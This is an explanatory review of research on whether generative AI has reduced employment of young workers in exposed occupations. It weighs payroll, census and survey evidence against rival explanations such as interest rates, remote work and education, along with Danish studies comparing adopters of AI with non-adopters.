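If AI is responsible for falling employment, the declines should be largest in occupations where people use it to replace work. The study tests this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which separates automation from augmentation (which the researchers call complementary use). They include both measures in one regression, along with the overall amount of AI use in each occupation.

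Among workers aged 22 to 25, one standard deviation more automation is associated with employment growth 9.8 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 1.8. The association shrinks steadily with age, to 0.6 points among workers over 50. Complementary use has no clear association with young people's employment, but is associated with 2.4 points higher growth at ages 41 to 49. Conversation records from later releases of the index give similar results, with automation associated with 8.4 points lower growth among the young.

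Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard this as their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting jobs. There is no obvious reason why a rise in interest rates would affect occupations differently depending on how people use Claude for them. But the occupations also differ in other ways. Accountants and receptionists rank high on automation, while registered nurses, maintenance workers and chief executives rank high on complementary use. Hospitals might need more nurses regardless of AI. The lab's online figures also show no clear relationship between complementary use and employment. The evidence that automation accompanies falling employment is stronger than the evidence that complementary use protects jobs.

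In a related test, the researchers had a language model rate 7,514 job titles by how much they rely on codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and manuals, and on tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations rich in codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations rich in tacit knowledge. Both results fit what one might expect from a technology trained on text. However, the codified knowledge result loses statistical significance after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may only mean that graduate jobs were doing badly. The tacit knowledge result holds after the same adjustment.

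The researchers also compared states by how much their residents use Claude relative to the size of the workforce. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest use. We would expect this pattern if AI were the cause. But states where AI is popular probably also have more technology firms, and those firms cut back after the pandemic for other reasons.

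### How the headline changed

The study's reported declines are 13%, 16% and 19%, but the 19% comes from a different calculation. The original version of August 2025 reported the 13%, using data through July. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported the 16%, using data through September. Both figures come from a regression that compares exposure groups within the same firm in the same month. If a software company cuts all its jobs at the same rate because it has lost investor support, the regression removes that effect. The 19% comes from the simple comparison of growth rates, which makes no such adjustment.

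The simple comparison gives 15% when applied to the data through July 2025, so the gap widened by four percentage points rather than six over the eleven months.

The within-firm estimate for the most exposed occupations has weakened. The researchers improved the matching of job titles to exposure scores, began to fill in missing titles, and reran the regression with the original rules for including firms. The decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from 11.7 log points (a log point is roughly one percent) to 5.3 and was no longer statistically significant. The decline for the next most exposed fifth grew slightly, from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. With looser rules that admit more firms, the declines were 6.8 and 11.3 log points respectively, and both were significant.

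Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasize the simple comparison because it "requires no modeling choices". It is easier to follow, but it still depends on the exposure score, the division into fifths and the treatment of missing job titles, and it drops an adjustment that made the latest result smaller. The lab publishes results by occupation, but the records are confidential, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis to see which version is most reliable.

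The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates the main comparisons every month, using a rolling five-year sample of firms. As of 21 October 2026, it reported that the declines among young workers in exposed occupations had persisted and deepened, with "muted" signs of a similar pattern up to age 34. But its breakdown by sex shows that the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was growing more slowly in the latest year reported. Since November 2022, young women's employment has shrunk by 4.5% a year in the most exposed fifth and grown by 1.3% a year in the least exposed, a difference of 5.8 percentage points a year. In the latest year, the difference was 1.8 points, because young women's employment was also falling in the least exposed fifth. For young men, the difference fell from 5.2 points a year to 4.2.

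### Records from nearly all employers

The ADP files cover the clients of one company. For national data, *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the US Census Bureau compiles from administrative records that link employers to their workers. These indicators cover most American jobs and include workers' ages but not their occupations, so Tucker compared industries within states. All the young people who work for insurers in Ohio, for example, would form one cell, and each cell has an exposure level.

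In the most exposed fifth of cells, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by a statistically adjusted 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It remained stable in less exposed industries. At the end of that period, in mid-2025, the simple comparison in the ADP data showed a shortfall of 15%. The two figures use different age ranges and exposure groups, so they are not strictly comparable, but it is significant that records from nearly all employers show a decline of similar size.

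Industry is a less precise measure of exposure than occupation. Classified by industry, a cleaner at an insurance company counts as highly exposed, and a billing clerk at a building firm does not. Errors like these usually make an estimate too small, as random errors in exposure scores do. But confounding may be worse, because industries have good and bad years for many reasons besides AI.

Tucker also found that most of the decline in employment came from fewer hires. By early 2025, the hiring *rate* had largely recovered, but only because employment had shrunk. Suppose a cell has 100 young workers and hires 40 a year, a rate of 40%. If employment falls to 88 and the cell hires 35 a year, the rate is again about 40%, though five fewer people get a job each year. A researcher who looked only at the rate would conclude that hiring was back to normal. Young people's earnings grew slightly more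 slowly in exposed industries, in line with the small changes in pay at ADP's clients.

The drop in hires began immediately after ChatGPT's release. This timing seems to favour AI as the cause, because a slow decline would not change pace in that quarter. The drop was mostly among young workers, whose hiring to replace departing staff fell abruptly compared with that of older workers in the same industries. Yet very few firms can have reorganized their work around a chatbot within weeks, so either employers stopped hiring in anticipation of AI's effects, or something else happened at about the same time. Tucker also finds some evidence that the trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, which makes the timing less conclusive.

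### How far the samples represent the country

ADP's clients in the study are larger than typical American firms, and hardly any have fewer than ten employees. The sample overrepresents manufacturing and wholesale trade and underrepresents shops, hotels and restaurants. It also includes only firms that survived for five and a half years. Their total employment grew by 6.3% from November 2022 to June 2026, about twice as fast as employment nationally. If young programmers increasingly found jobs at start-ups instead of established firms, the sample would show the decline at established firms but miss the start-up jobs.

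The researchers therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau. In the ADP data, employment of people aged 22 to 25 grew 13.2 percentage points less from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, it grew 2.2 points less, with a confidence interval from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. Because that interval includes zero, the country as a whole may have had no gap by 2024.

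The table divides the comparison by sector. The survey figures in it cover only full-time employees, to match the ADP sample.

| Sector | ADP gap (points) | Survey gap (points) | 95 percent interval for the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 | −35.3 to −7.2 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −10.9 | −4.9 | −14.2 to +4.3 |
| Leisure and other services | −8.0 | −1.5 | −14.1 to +11.1 |
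| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 | +10.4 to +38.6 |
| Goods production | −3.7 | +5.7 | −2.3 to +13.6 |
| All sectors | −13.2 | −1.9 | −5.9 to +2.0 |

The two sources give similar estimates for the white-collar sectors in the first row. These sectors employ 34% of the young workers in the ADP sample and 22% of those in the survey, but this difference explains little of the overall discrepancy. The average of the five ADP gaps is −12.6 points when weighted by ADP's own mix of sectors and −10.9 points when weighted by the survey's mix.

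Most of the disagreement comes from the education, health and public administration sector. In the survey, young people's employment in that sector fell by 12% in the least exposed jobs and rose by 13% in the most exposed. In the ADP data, employment rose in both groups. Part of the difference may come from the survey's weights, the number of people each respondent represents. In 2024 the Census Bureau revised its population estimates with a new method for counting immigrants. The weights of young people in less exposed jobs fell by more than those of other young people, so those jobs appear to have shrunk. The bureau advises against comparing totals across these years where possible. When the researchers counted respondents without weights, the overall gap for full-time employees grew from −1.9 to −4.2 points, which still leaves about 9 points of the disagreement unexplained.

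The best-supported conclusion is that young people fared worse in exposed white-collar jobs than in less exposed ones. The size of the national gap is much less certain. Tucker found the same association in most sectors, using records that have much less sampling error than the survey, which suggests that the survey's 2-point estimate is too low. A firm answer would require monthly data on nearly every worker, including age and occupation, and no American data set has all of these.

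The monthly Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, includes too few people to track narrow groups of workers reliably. It reaches about 60,000 households, but in any month it includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. Estimated employment in such small groups often jumps by 20% from one month to the next. The survey can support broader comparisons. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used it to make such comparisons and found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026.

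### Why the researchers call their facts descriptive

Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that their patterns "cannot be read as causal effects of AI". As a description, the 19% means only that exposed occupations would have needed 19% more young workers to match the growth of the others. Treating it as the effect of AI also requires the parallel trends assumption, which here means that without AI, the number of young workers would have changed by the same percentage in both groups of occupations.

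The study's own results give reasons to doubt it. Employment in exposed occupations was already falling relative to the others before November 2022, after a boom early in the pandemic, and the estimated gap halves when the researchers account for the share of graduates. The researchers also don't know which firms in the sample used AI. ADP removes its clients' names, so the researchers can't link the payrolls to any record of adoption, and the estimates treat firms that adopted AI the same as firms that didn't.

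## Ruling out other causes of the same decline

AI is one of several possible reasons why young people's employment fell in exposed occupations. In the three years before ChatGPT's release, office workers began working from home, technology firms hired heavily and then stopped, and the Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate rises in forty years. Another cause could explain the payroll records only if it hurt exposed occupations more than others, hurt young workers much more than their older colleagues, and kept doing so into 2026.

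### Estimates with controls

Researchers usually test a rival cause by adding it to the regression as a *control*. The regression then compares occupations that differ in AI exposure but are alike in, say, their sensitivity to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this for their main comparison, the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

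| Control added | Gap in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote work advertisements and graduates together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

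Of the controls, only the share of graduates changes the estimate much. But a control accounts for another cause only to the extent that it measures that cause. If interest rates are poorly measured, controlling for them will hardly change the estimate, even if they caused most of the decline.

### Interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet argue for rising interest rates as an explanation of the decline. Job advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates, and fell for the rest of the year. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, which the two economists regard as especially sensitive to the cost of capital. In the least exposed fifth, the share is less than 2%. They also doubt that AI could have affected employment so soon. Almost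 half of the decline recorded by 2025 among young software developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before the release of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with the data protection that large firms require.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied using existing estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations with high AI exposure were less sensitive to rates on average, largely because construction work is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. When they split occupations at the median sensitivity, those most exposed to AI did worse in both halves. They acknowledge weaknesses in this measure. It is coarser than the AI scores and doesn't distinguish young workers from old. It also comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects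 on goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how higher rates in 2022 affected software companies that depended on cheap capital.

Tucker traced how employment in each industry moved after unexpected changes in monetary policy, without using occupational scores. Industries highly exposed to AI were not particularly sensitive to these changes. Even so, monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the 12 percent relative decline in young people's employment by mid-2025, or about 3 percentage points. Tucker found no evidence that it could explain the sudden drop in hires.

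Frank and colleagues found a far larger role for interest rates. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in 22 broad occupational groups. They first found that after ChatGPT's release, risk rose sharply in the groups exposed to AI. When they let the effect of exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's policy rate, the effect specific to the months after the release was no longer statistically significant.

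This result shows how fragile the simple before-and-after estimate is, but it isn't strong evidence that interest rates caused the decline. The policy rate was near zero until March 2022 and above 5% by the middle of 2023, so it separates the earlier months from the later ones almost as well as the release of ChatGPT does, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two with a regression. Also, unemployment claims come from people who have lost a job, whereas the decline in the payroll records comes from firms not hiring young people, most of whom can't claim unemployment benefits.

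Interest rates levelled off and then fell, yet the gap among young workers kept widening until at least June 2026. Higher rates could well have caused some of the decline in 2022 and 2023, but they don't explain the later part well. In their February 2026 reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that when they compared exposure groups within the same firm, the decline became significant only in 2024, and that the earlier decline was probably at least partly due to other factors.

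### Remote work

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation because it could plausibly harm only young workers, and comparing them with older workers would then not rule it out. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) describe how this could happen. Firms hire beginners partly as an investment, since a beginner takes up a senior colleague's time now and becomes a senior worker later. If juniors are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when working remotely, the investment costs more and pays off later, so firms shift their hiring towards experienced people. They cite research in which software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback.

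The jobs that people can do from home are mostly the ones that AI can help with. Lambert and Schindler measured an occupation's exposure to remote work as the share of its job advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one remote day a week. Across 683 occupations, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.77 with β, the task-based AI exposure score.

They then examined 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. On its own, one standard deviation more AI exposure went with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. With remote work in the same regression, the figure was 0.41 points. The estimate for remote work barely changed, going from 1.69 points to 1.42. A standard formula for omitted variables links these numbers:

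AI estimate alone = AI estimate with control + (remote work estimate with control × overlap)
−1.34 = −0.41 + (−1.42 × 0.655)

The published estimates imply an overlap of 0.655, so remote work exposure rises by 0.655 standard deviations with each standard deviation of AI exposure. A regression that includes both therefore attributes about 70% of AI's apparent effect, 0.93 of the 1.34 points, to remote work.

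A regression with two overlapping measures tends to attribute the effect to the better-measured one, and job advertisements may record remote work more accurately than β records exposure to AI. Lambert and Schindler checked this with simulated data in which AI caused the entire decline. Even when they added random noise as large as the AI score's real variation, the regression wrongly attributed the decline to remote work in only 4.8% of runs. This result is reassuring about random noise, but it reveals little about errors related to education and pay, which are likely in exposure scores and also likely to be related to remote work.

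In another test, they compared firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with firms that didn't, after matching them on exposure to both AI and remote work. From 2023 to 2025, hiring and advertising for junior or less experienced workers fell by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that offered remote work. This is better evidence than an occupational score because it is based on what firms did, but the test had no comparable measure of AI adoption. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work suggesting that firms with remote staff were more likely to adopt generative AI later, so some of the difference could still be due to AI.

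In the ADP payroll data, by contrast, adding the same remote work measure only reduces the gap from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Employment growth among young workers was also slower in exposed occupations that people can't easily do from home, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists.

To find out why, Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll records as closely as they could. AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires, so the disagreement seems to come mostly from the data. Lambert and Schindler used LinkedIn profiles, which people write about themselves, while the payroll records cover wage payments at large, surviving American firms. Lambert and Schindler also define juniors by the seniority of the job, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues define them by age. If a bank stops hiring 23-year-olds as analysts and hires 35-year-old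 career changers into the same junior posts, the payroll study would record a decline and the LinkedIn study would not. Until someone applies both definitions to the same hires, it is hard to say which result to trust.

The two causes may also have worked together. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an article in the economics newsletter Forked Lightning, argues that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate tasks that machines could process. If AI can replace a trainee only where remote work has already put the trainee's tasks into tickets and shared documents, then the decline required both causes, and there is no correct way to divide it between them.

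### The technology boom and a change in tax law

Technology firms hired heavily early in the pandemic, and job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 before falling sharply. Since developers are among the workers most exposed to AI, the end of this boom could look like an effect of ChatGPT. Researchers can test for this fairly easily by leaving the industry out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped all computer occupations, their estimate for young workers was essentially unchanged, and when they dropped technology firms, it became only slightly smaller.

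The same test applies to a less familiar possible cause, a change to Section 174 of the American tax code. From tax year 2022, firms had to deduct domestic research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. In a simplified example, a start-up earns $1 million and spends all of it on developers' salaries. Under the old rule it had no taxable profit. If it can deduct only a fifth of the salaries in the first year, it owes tax on $800,000 that it has already spent. Frank and colleagues list this change among the possible causes of the downturn, but call it a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on employment. The change may well have reduced hiring of developers, but it is much less likely to explain why employers also hired fewer young people in other exposed occupations.

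### Education

Controlling for the share of graduates matters most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap among young workers fell from 17.9 to 9.1 points. In their panel that starts in 2021, it fell from 19.3 to 5.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Atkinson and Yamco, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, also name education as a possible explanation other than AI for the pattern among young workers.

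There are good reasons to treat education as a confounder. Recent graduates took some of their classes online, and employers may have found them less prepared. Demand for graduates could also have weakened for other reasons. Because exposed occupations employ more graduates, either change would reduce young people's employment in exposed jobs even if AI had no effect. In that case, the estimate that controls for education, 9.1 points, is the better one.

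But the control may also remove part of AI's own effect. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach from books, so an occupation's share of graduates may indicate how much of its work AI can do. Suppose that AI is the only cause of the decline, and that each standard deviation of true exposure lowers employment growth by 10 points. Researchers can't observe true exposure, but they have β and the share of graduates, each of which equals true exposure plus an unrelated error that varies as much as exposure does. A regression on β alone gives an estimate of −5, because of the attenuation explained earlier. A regression on both divides the effect between them and gives −3.3 for each. The estimate for β has shrunk by a third, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that education explains part of the decline.

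Controls that AI can change are even riskier. Suppose AI reduces employment by 10%, entirely because firms advertise fewer jobs. If a researcher controls for the number of advertisements in 2024, the regression compares occupations with equally many advertisements and shows no effect. Economists call such a variable a *bad control* because it lies on the path from cause to outcome. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid the most obvious form of the problem by using the share of graduates in 2017, which ChatGPT can't have altered. Their within-firm comparison is more vulnerable because it would remove any effect AI had by making the whole firm smaller.

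Comparing occupations with similar education is also difficult because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves no barely exposed graduate jobs for comparison. This is partly why the standard error rises from 3.6 to 5.3 points. The 95% confidence interval around the 9.1-point estimate runs from a gap of about 19.5 points to a small advantage for exposed jobs, so it includes both zero and the original 17.9 points.

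Splitting the occupations by their share of graduates gives a clearer picture than the regression. In occupations where more than 70% of workers are graduates, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure to AI made little difference. In occupations where fewer than 30% are graduates, young people's employment rose in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed, and this divergence extended to workers up to age 30. A weak market for graduates can't explain that divergence, since most workers in these jobs don't have degrees, but it may well explain much of the fall in employment among young accountants and consultants.

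Frank and colleagues tested whether AI has devalued what universities teach. They used millions of course syllabuses to score how much each graduate's coursework overlapped with tasks that language models can do. If AI had devalued these skills, graduates with high scores should have fared worse after ChatGPT's release. Instead, they found jobs slightly sooner than other graduates, and those who entered highly exposed occupations were slightly better paid. The differences are small, and students choose their courses, so this is only modest evidence against the idea that controlling for education removes an effect of AI.

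Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the estimates with and without education as the ends of a range, from 9 to 18 points. That is sensible, but the true effect could fall outside the range. Another confounder could put it below 9 points, and sampling error alone could move either end by several points.

### Ordinary downturns

Young people usually suffer most when hiring slows. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether earlier recessions also hit young workers hardest in the industries now considered exposed to AI. They used the same Census records as Tucker, for the 21 states with data since 2000. They compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44. The table gives changes in employment in log points.

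| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2022 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Triple difference | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The triple differences are nearly the same, although language models could not have replaced trainees in 2001 or 2008. A relative decline among young workers in exposed industries, even one this large, therefore does not by itself show that AI was the cause.

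But the other rows differ. Employment of older workers also fell in both earlier periods, as one would expect in a recession. In the latest period, it held steady or grew in exposed industries and grew in others. Meng and Chen also calculated the triple difference for 30 three-year windows outside the 2007–2009 recession. The middle 95 percent ranged from −8.4 to +8.3, so −17.8 is very unusual for normal times. A general downturn could produce the gap between young and old workers, but the United States was not in recession in the latest period.

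Much of the contrast could still come from a few sectors that were doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI. When Meng and Chen randomly reassigned exposure among industries within the same broad sector, they got a triple difference at least as large as their actual estimate about 12% of the time. They also tried to test directly whether monetary policy explained the decline, but their measure of interest rate sensitivity was too weak to rule it out.

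### A decline that began before ChatGPT

The job market for exposed occupations was already weakening before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which supports several of these explanations. Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in these occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after the release. Using more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, they also found that graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less successful than earlier cohorts at getting highly exposed jobs, and that this shortfall appeared months before the release. The same graduates were also underrepresented in highly paid jobs, which suggests that the market for good first jobs was weak in general.

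Job advertisements provide similar evidence. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), an article on the New York Fed's research blog, compares advertisements in occupations with high and low observed exposure to AI. The gap between the two groups opened before 2022, showed no clear break afterwards, and stabilized after 2023. Within highly exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior roles followed broadly similar trends.

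Even if a decline began too early for AI to have started it, AI could have contributed later. The unemployment figures begin from an unusually low point in early 2022, so some of the rise was probably a return to normal. AI could also have replaced an earlier cause without a visible break in the trend, especially if firms adopted it gradually. In Texas, the gap in job advertisements seems to have kept widening. The Dallas Fed estimates that established firms with more exposure to AI had cut their advertisements by 5 to 6 percent by the middle of 2024 and by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026.

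The monthly household survey suggests an even later start. Comparing workers aged 22 to 25 with those aged 30 to 49, Meng and Chen found a triple difference of only −1.8 log points from November 2022 to June 2025, followed by −12.7 from July 2025 to September 2026. Subtracting the trend from 2018 to 2022 left the later figure almost unchanged at −13.3, but it was no longer statistically significant. AI explains this timing much better than the interest rate rises of 2022 do. However, the result shrinks to −2.0 when every combination of occupation, state and month is weighted equally, so it is weak evidence.

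### How much an earlier trend could explain

How much of the decline one attributes to AI depends on what one believes about the earlier trend. In the payroll records, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. That gain was gone by November 2022, and by June 2026 relative employment had fallen by about 17 more points.

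The following rough calculation uses these published figures, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not make it. June 2020 to November 2022 is 29 months, and November 2022 to June 2026 is another 43.

earlier trend = −13 / 29 = −0.45 points a month
trend continued to June 2026 = −0.45 × 43 = −19 points

If the earlier trend had continued without AI, exposed jobs would have lost 19 points, slightly more than the 17 they did lose, so AI would explain none of the decline. If the earlier fall was only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped in November 2022, when exposed jobs returned to their old level. All 17 points of the later decline would then need another cause.

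Brynjolfsson and colleagues favour the second assumption. They point out that after a temporary boom ended, the gap should have returned to its old level and stayed there, but it kept widening for more than three years. This is a good argument against temporary causes, including the boom in technology hiring, but not against a lasting change that began in 2020. Remote work and disrupted schooling could both have kept widening the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues name both, alongside AI, as possible contributors.

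### Why a flat line before the event proves little

Noisy data can hide a pre-trend, as in the Medicaid example, so a study that finds none may still have this problem. Suppose that exposed jobs lose 3 points a year relative to others for reasons unrelated to AI. A researcher checks whether the gap changed in the year before ChatGPT, using an estimate with a standard error of 3 points. The estimated change is significant only if it exceeds 5.9 points, so the researcher misses the drift 83% of the time. Over the next three and a half years, the drift adds up to more than 10 points, which the researcher attributes to AI.

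The econometrician Jonathan Roth has shown that selecting studies by this test can even make the bias worse. If exposed jobs are in steady decline, the years before the event look flat only by chance. This can happen when the last period before the event, which is the baseline for all the others, is unusually good for exposed jobs. That high baseline also makes all the later periods look worse. If journals prefer studies with flat lines before the event, they will publish more of these exaggerated estimates.

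Lambert and Schindler's results show how a pre-trend test can miss a confounder. In their comparison within firms, the event study with AI exposure alone showed a decline after 2022 and no sign of a pre-trend. When they added remote work, the estimate fell from 1.59 points to 0.45. Remote work had spread before ChatGPT, but if it affected junior hiring with a delay, as they suggest, the effect would not have appeared in the earlier years.

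### Bounding the estimate

Rambachan and Roth's method limits the drift after the event to the fastest drift seen before it. Researchers can tighten or loosen this limit by multiplying it by a number, M, and then recalculating the range of possible effects. The smallest M at which the range includes zero is the *breakdown value*. A high breakdown value means that only drift much faster than any seen before the event could explain the result away.

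For a rough version with the payroll figures, take the decline from 2020 to 2022 as the earlier drift. The range, in percentage points, is

effect = −17 ± 19 × M

| M | Range of possible effects |
|---|---|
| 0 | −17 |
| 0.25 | −22 to −12 |
| 0.5 | −27 to −7 |
| 1 | −36 to +2 |

The breakdown value is 17/19, or about 0.9. Accounting for sampling error in the later decline lowers it to about 0.5. The conclusion that something new happened after November 2022 therefore holds if the earlier trend continued at up to about half its speed, but not if it continued at full speed.

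Even this range is only this narrow because it leaves out the rise in 2020, which was faster than the fall that followed. If exposed jobs gained their 13 points within half a year, the fastest earlier drift was more than 2 points a month. Over 43 months, drift at that rate could add up to more than 90 points in either direction, which would make the range useless. Leaving out that period is reasonable, because few people would expect another shock like the spring of 2020 to last for three and a half years.

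Rambachan and Roth also offer a version that limits how much the slope of the trend can change from one period to the next. If the slope can't change at all, the payroll figures give an effect of +2 points. Any negative estimate therefore depends on the earlier decline in exposed jobs slowing after November 2022 if there had been no AI. Anyone who attributes the later decline to AI has to explain why it would have slowed.

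## Comparing adopters of AI with non-adopters

If AI caused the fall in young people's employment, the fall should be steepest at employers that use AI. Exposure scores can't test this, because every accountant gets the same score whether or not their firm uses AI. Several research teams have therefore found out which workers and firms use AI and compared these *adopters* with everyone else.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters avoids much of the confounding in the payroll studies. Two accounting firms in the same city face the same interest rates and recruit from the same universities. If only one adopts AI, subtracting the other's change in employment from its own cancels these shared influences. But a firm's decision to adopt AI, unlike an occupation's exposure score, may well depend on how the firm is doing.

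### Who adopts

Suppose two software firms each employ 100 people. One raises enough money from investors to grow to 130 people and spends some of it on AI. The AI replaces ten workers, so the firm ends up with 120. The other firm doesn't adopt AI and stays at 100.

estimate = true effect + (adopter's growth without AI − non-adopter's growth without AI)
+20 = −10 + (30 − 0)

If AI removed ten jobs at the firms that adopted it, a comparison with non-adopters could still show a gain of twenty, because the firms and workers that take up AI already differ from those that don't. This problem is called *selection into adoption*. It can also make AI's effect on jobs look worse than it is, for instance if struggling firms adopt AI to save money.

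Firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched payments made through Ramp, an expense management company, to workforce records for 21,559 American firms. In the year before they adopted AI, the typical adopter's headcount grew by 6.0%, compared with 1.6% at firms that never adopted. Venture capital funds had invested in 34% of the adopters and in fewer than 10% of the others. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that adopters in Italy are mostly larger, more knowledge-intensive firms with higher labour costs.

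Remote work, the most serious rival explanation for the payroll results, could also distort comparisons of adopters with non-adopters. According to *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), firms that offered more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later adopted more generative AI. If remote work also makes firms less willing to train beginners, researchers who compare the two groups will wrongly attribute some of that reluctance to AI.

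### Danish workers and their employers

Humlum and Vestergaard have the best data for this kind of comparison. In late 2024, Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, journalism, teaching and software development, to answer questions about AI chatbots. It sent the invitations to the digital mailbox that every Dane has for official post. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces replied. Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to tax records of each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024.

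In the survey, about 43% of workers had an employer that encouraged chatbot use, and 6% had one that banned it. Even where the employer offered no encouragement, training or company chatbot, 41% of workers had tried a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use but offered nothing else, 76% had tried one and 18% used one daily.

To find out whether chatbot users fared differently after November 2022, the researchers estimated a regression that can be written as

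Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜXᵢ + βₜAᵢ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the logarithm of worker i's earnings in month t, so differences in it are roughly percentages. The constant αᵢ accounts for everything permanent about the worker, such as talent. Xᵢ contains occupation, age, gender and experience. λₜ can change every month, so the faster pay growth of young people doesn't count as an effect of chatbots. Aᵢ is 1 for chatbot users and 0 for the comparison group, non-users whose employers didn't encourage use. The result of interest is βₜ, the change since November 2022 in the pay gap between users and similar non-users. εᵢₜ is the variation in earnings that the other terms don't explain.

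In a simple comparison, chatbot users earned more than non-users of the same age, gender, experience and occupation. The gap was about 9% for those whose employers encouraged chatbots and 4% for those whose employers didn't. But the same people had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. If a worker's advantage was 9% in both November 2022 and December 2024, βₜ is zero, and the researchers' estimates were close to that. Economists had a similar dispute over office computers in the 1990s. Alan Krueger found that workers who used computers earned more. John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied that workers who used pencils also earned more, so the gap might not be an effect of computers.

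The month-by-month estimates rule out an effect on earnings of more than 3% in either direction. They also show users' pay rising slightly faster than other people's, a trend that began before chatbots arrived. When Humlum and Vestergaard added a separate steady trend for users to the regression, the estimates were almost exactly zero and ruled out average effects above 2%. The 3% limit is safer, because adjusting for the trend can also remove a real effect that builds up gradually. They note that the adjustment absorbs part of the change in another outcome, moves between occupations.

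The result was the same for hours worked, and for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a statistically significant effect, though the estimates for individual occupations are imprecise. Almost all users (97.7%) also said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

### Young workers in Danish workplaces

In Denmark, as in the United States, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen in several occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and marketing. Humlum and Vestergaard could check whether the fall happened at employers that had adopted AI, which the ADP researchers couldn't do.

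Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use changed their total hours by no more than 2% relative to other workplaces. The share of young people among their staff changed by no more than a third of a percentage point. Even workplaces that also provided a company chatbot and training showed no detectable difference.

The researchers also worked out how much of the national decline adoption could explain at most. Young people's share of employment was about 8% and fell by about 0.6 points between October 2022 and December 2024. If every encouraging workplace had seen the largest fall that the estimates allow, the contribution to the total would be

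0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

That is about a quarter of the decline in the worst case, and the best estimate is close to zero.

The survey sampled people who were working in the 11 occupations in June 2024, so it excluded anyone who had already left them, such as a journalist who had lost her job and become a bus driver. The workplace estimates partly solve this, because the researchers used registers to follow everyone who had worked at each workplace before ChatGPT, including those who left. These estimates still omit workplaces that had closed by 2024.

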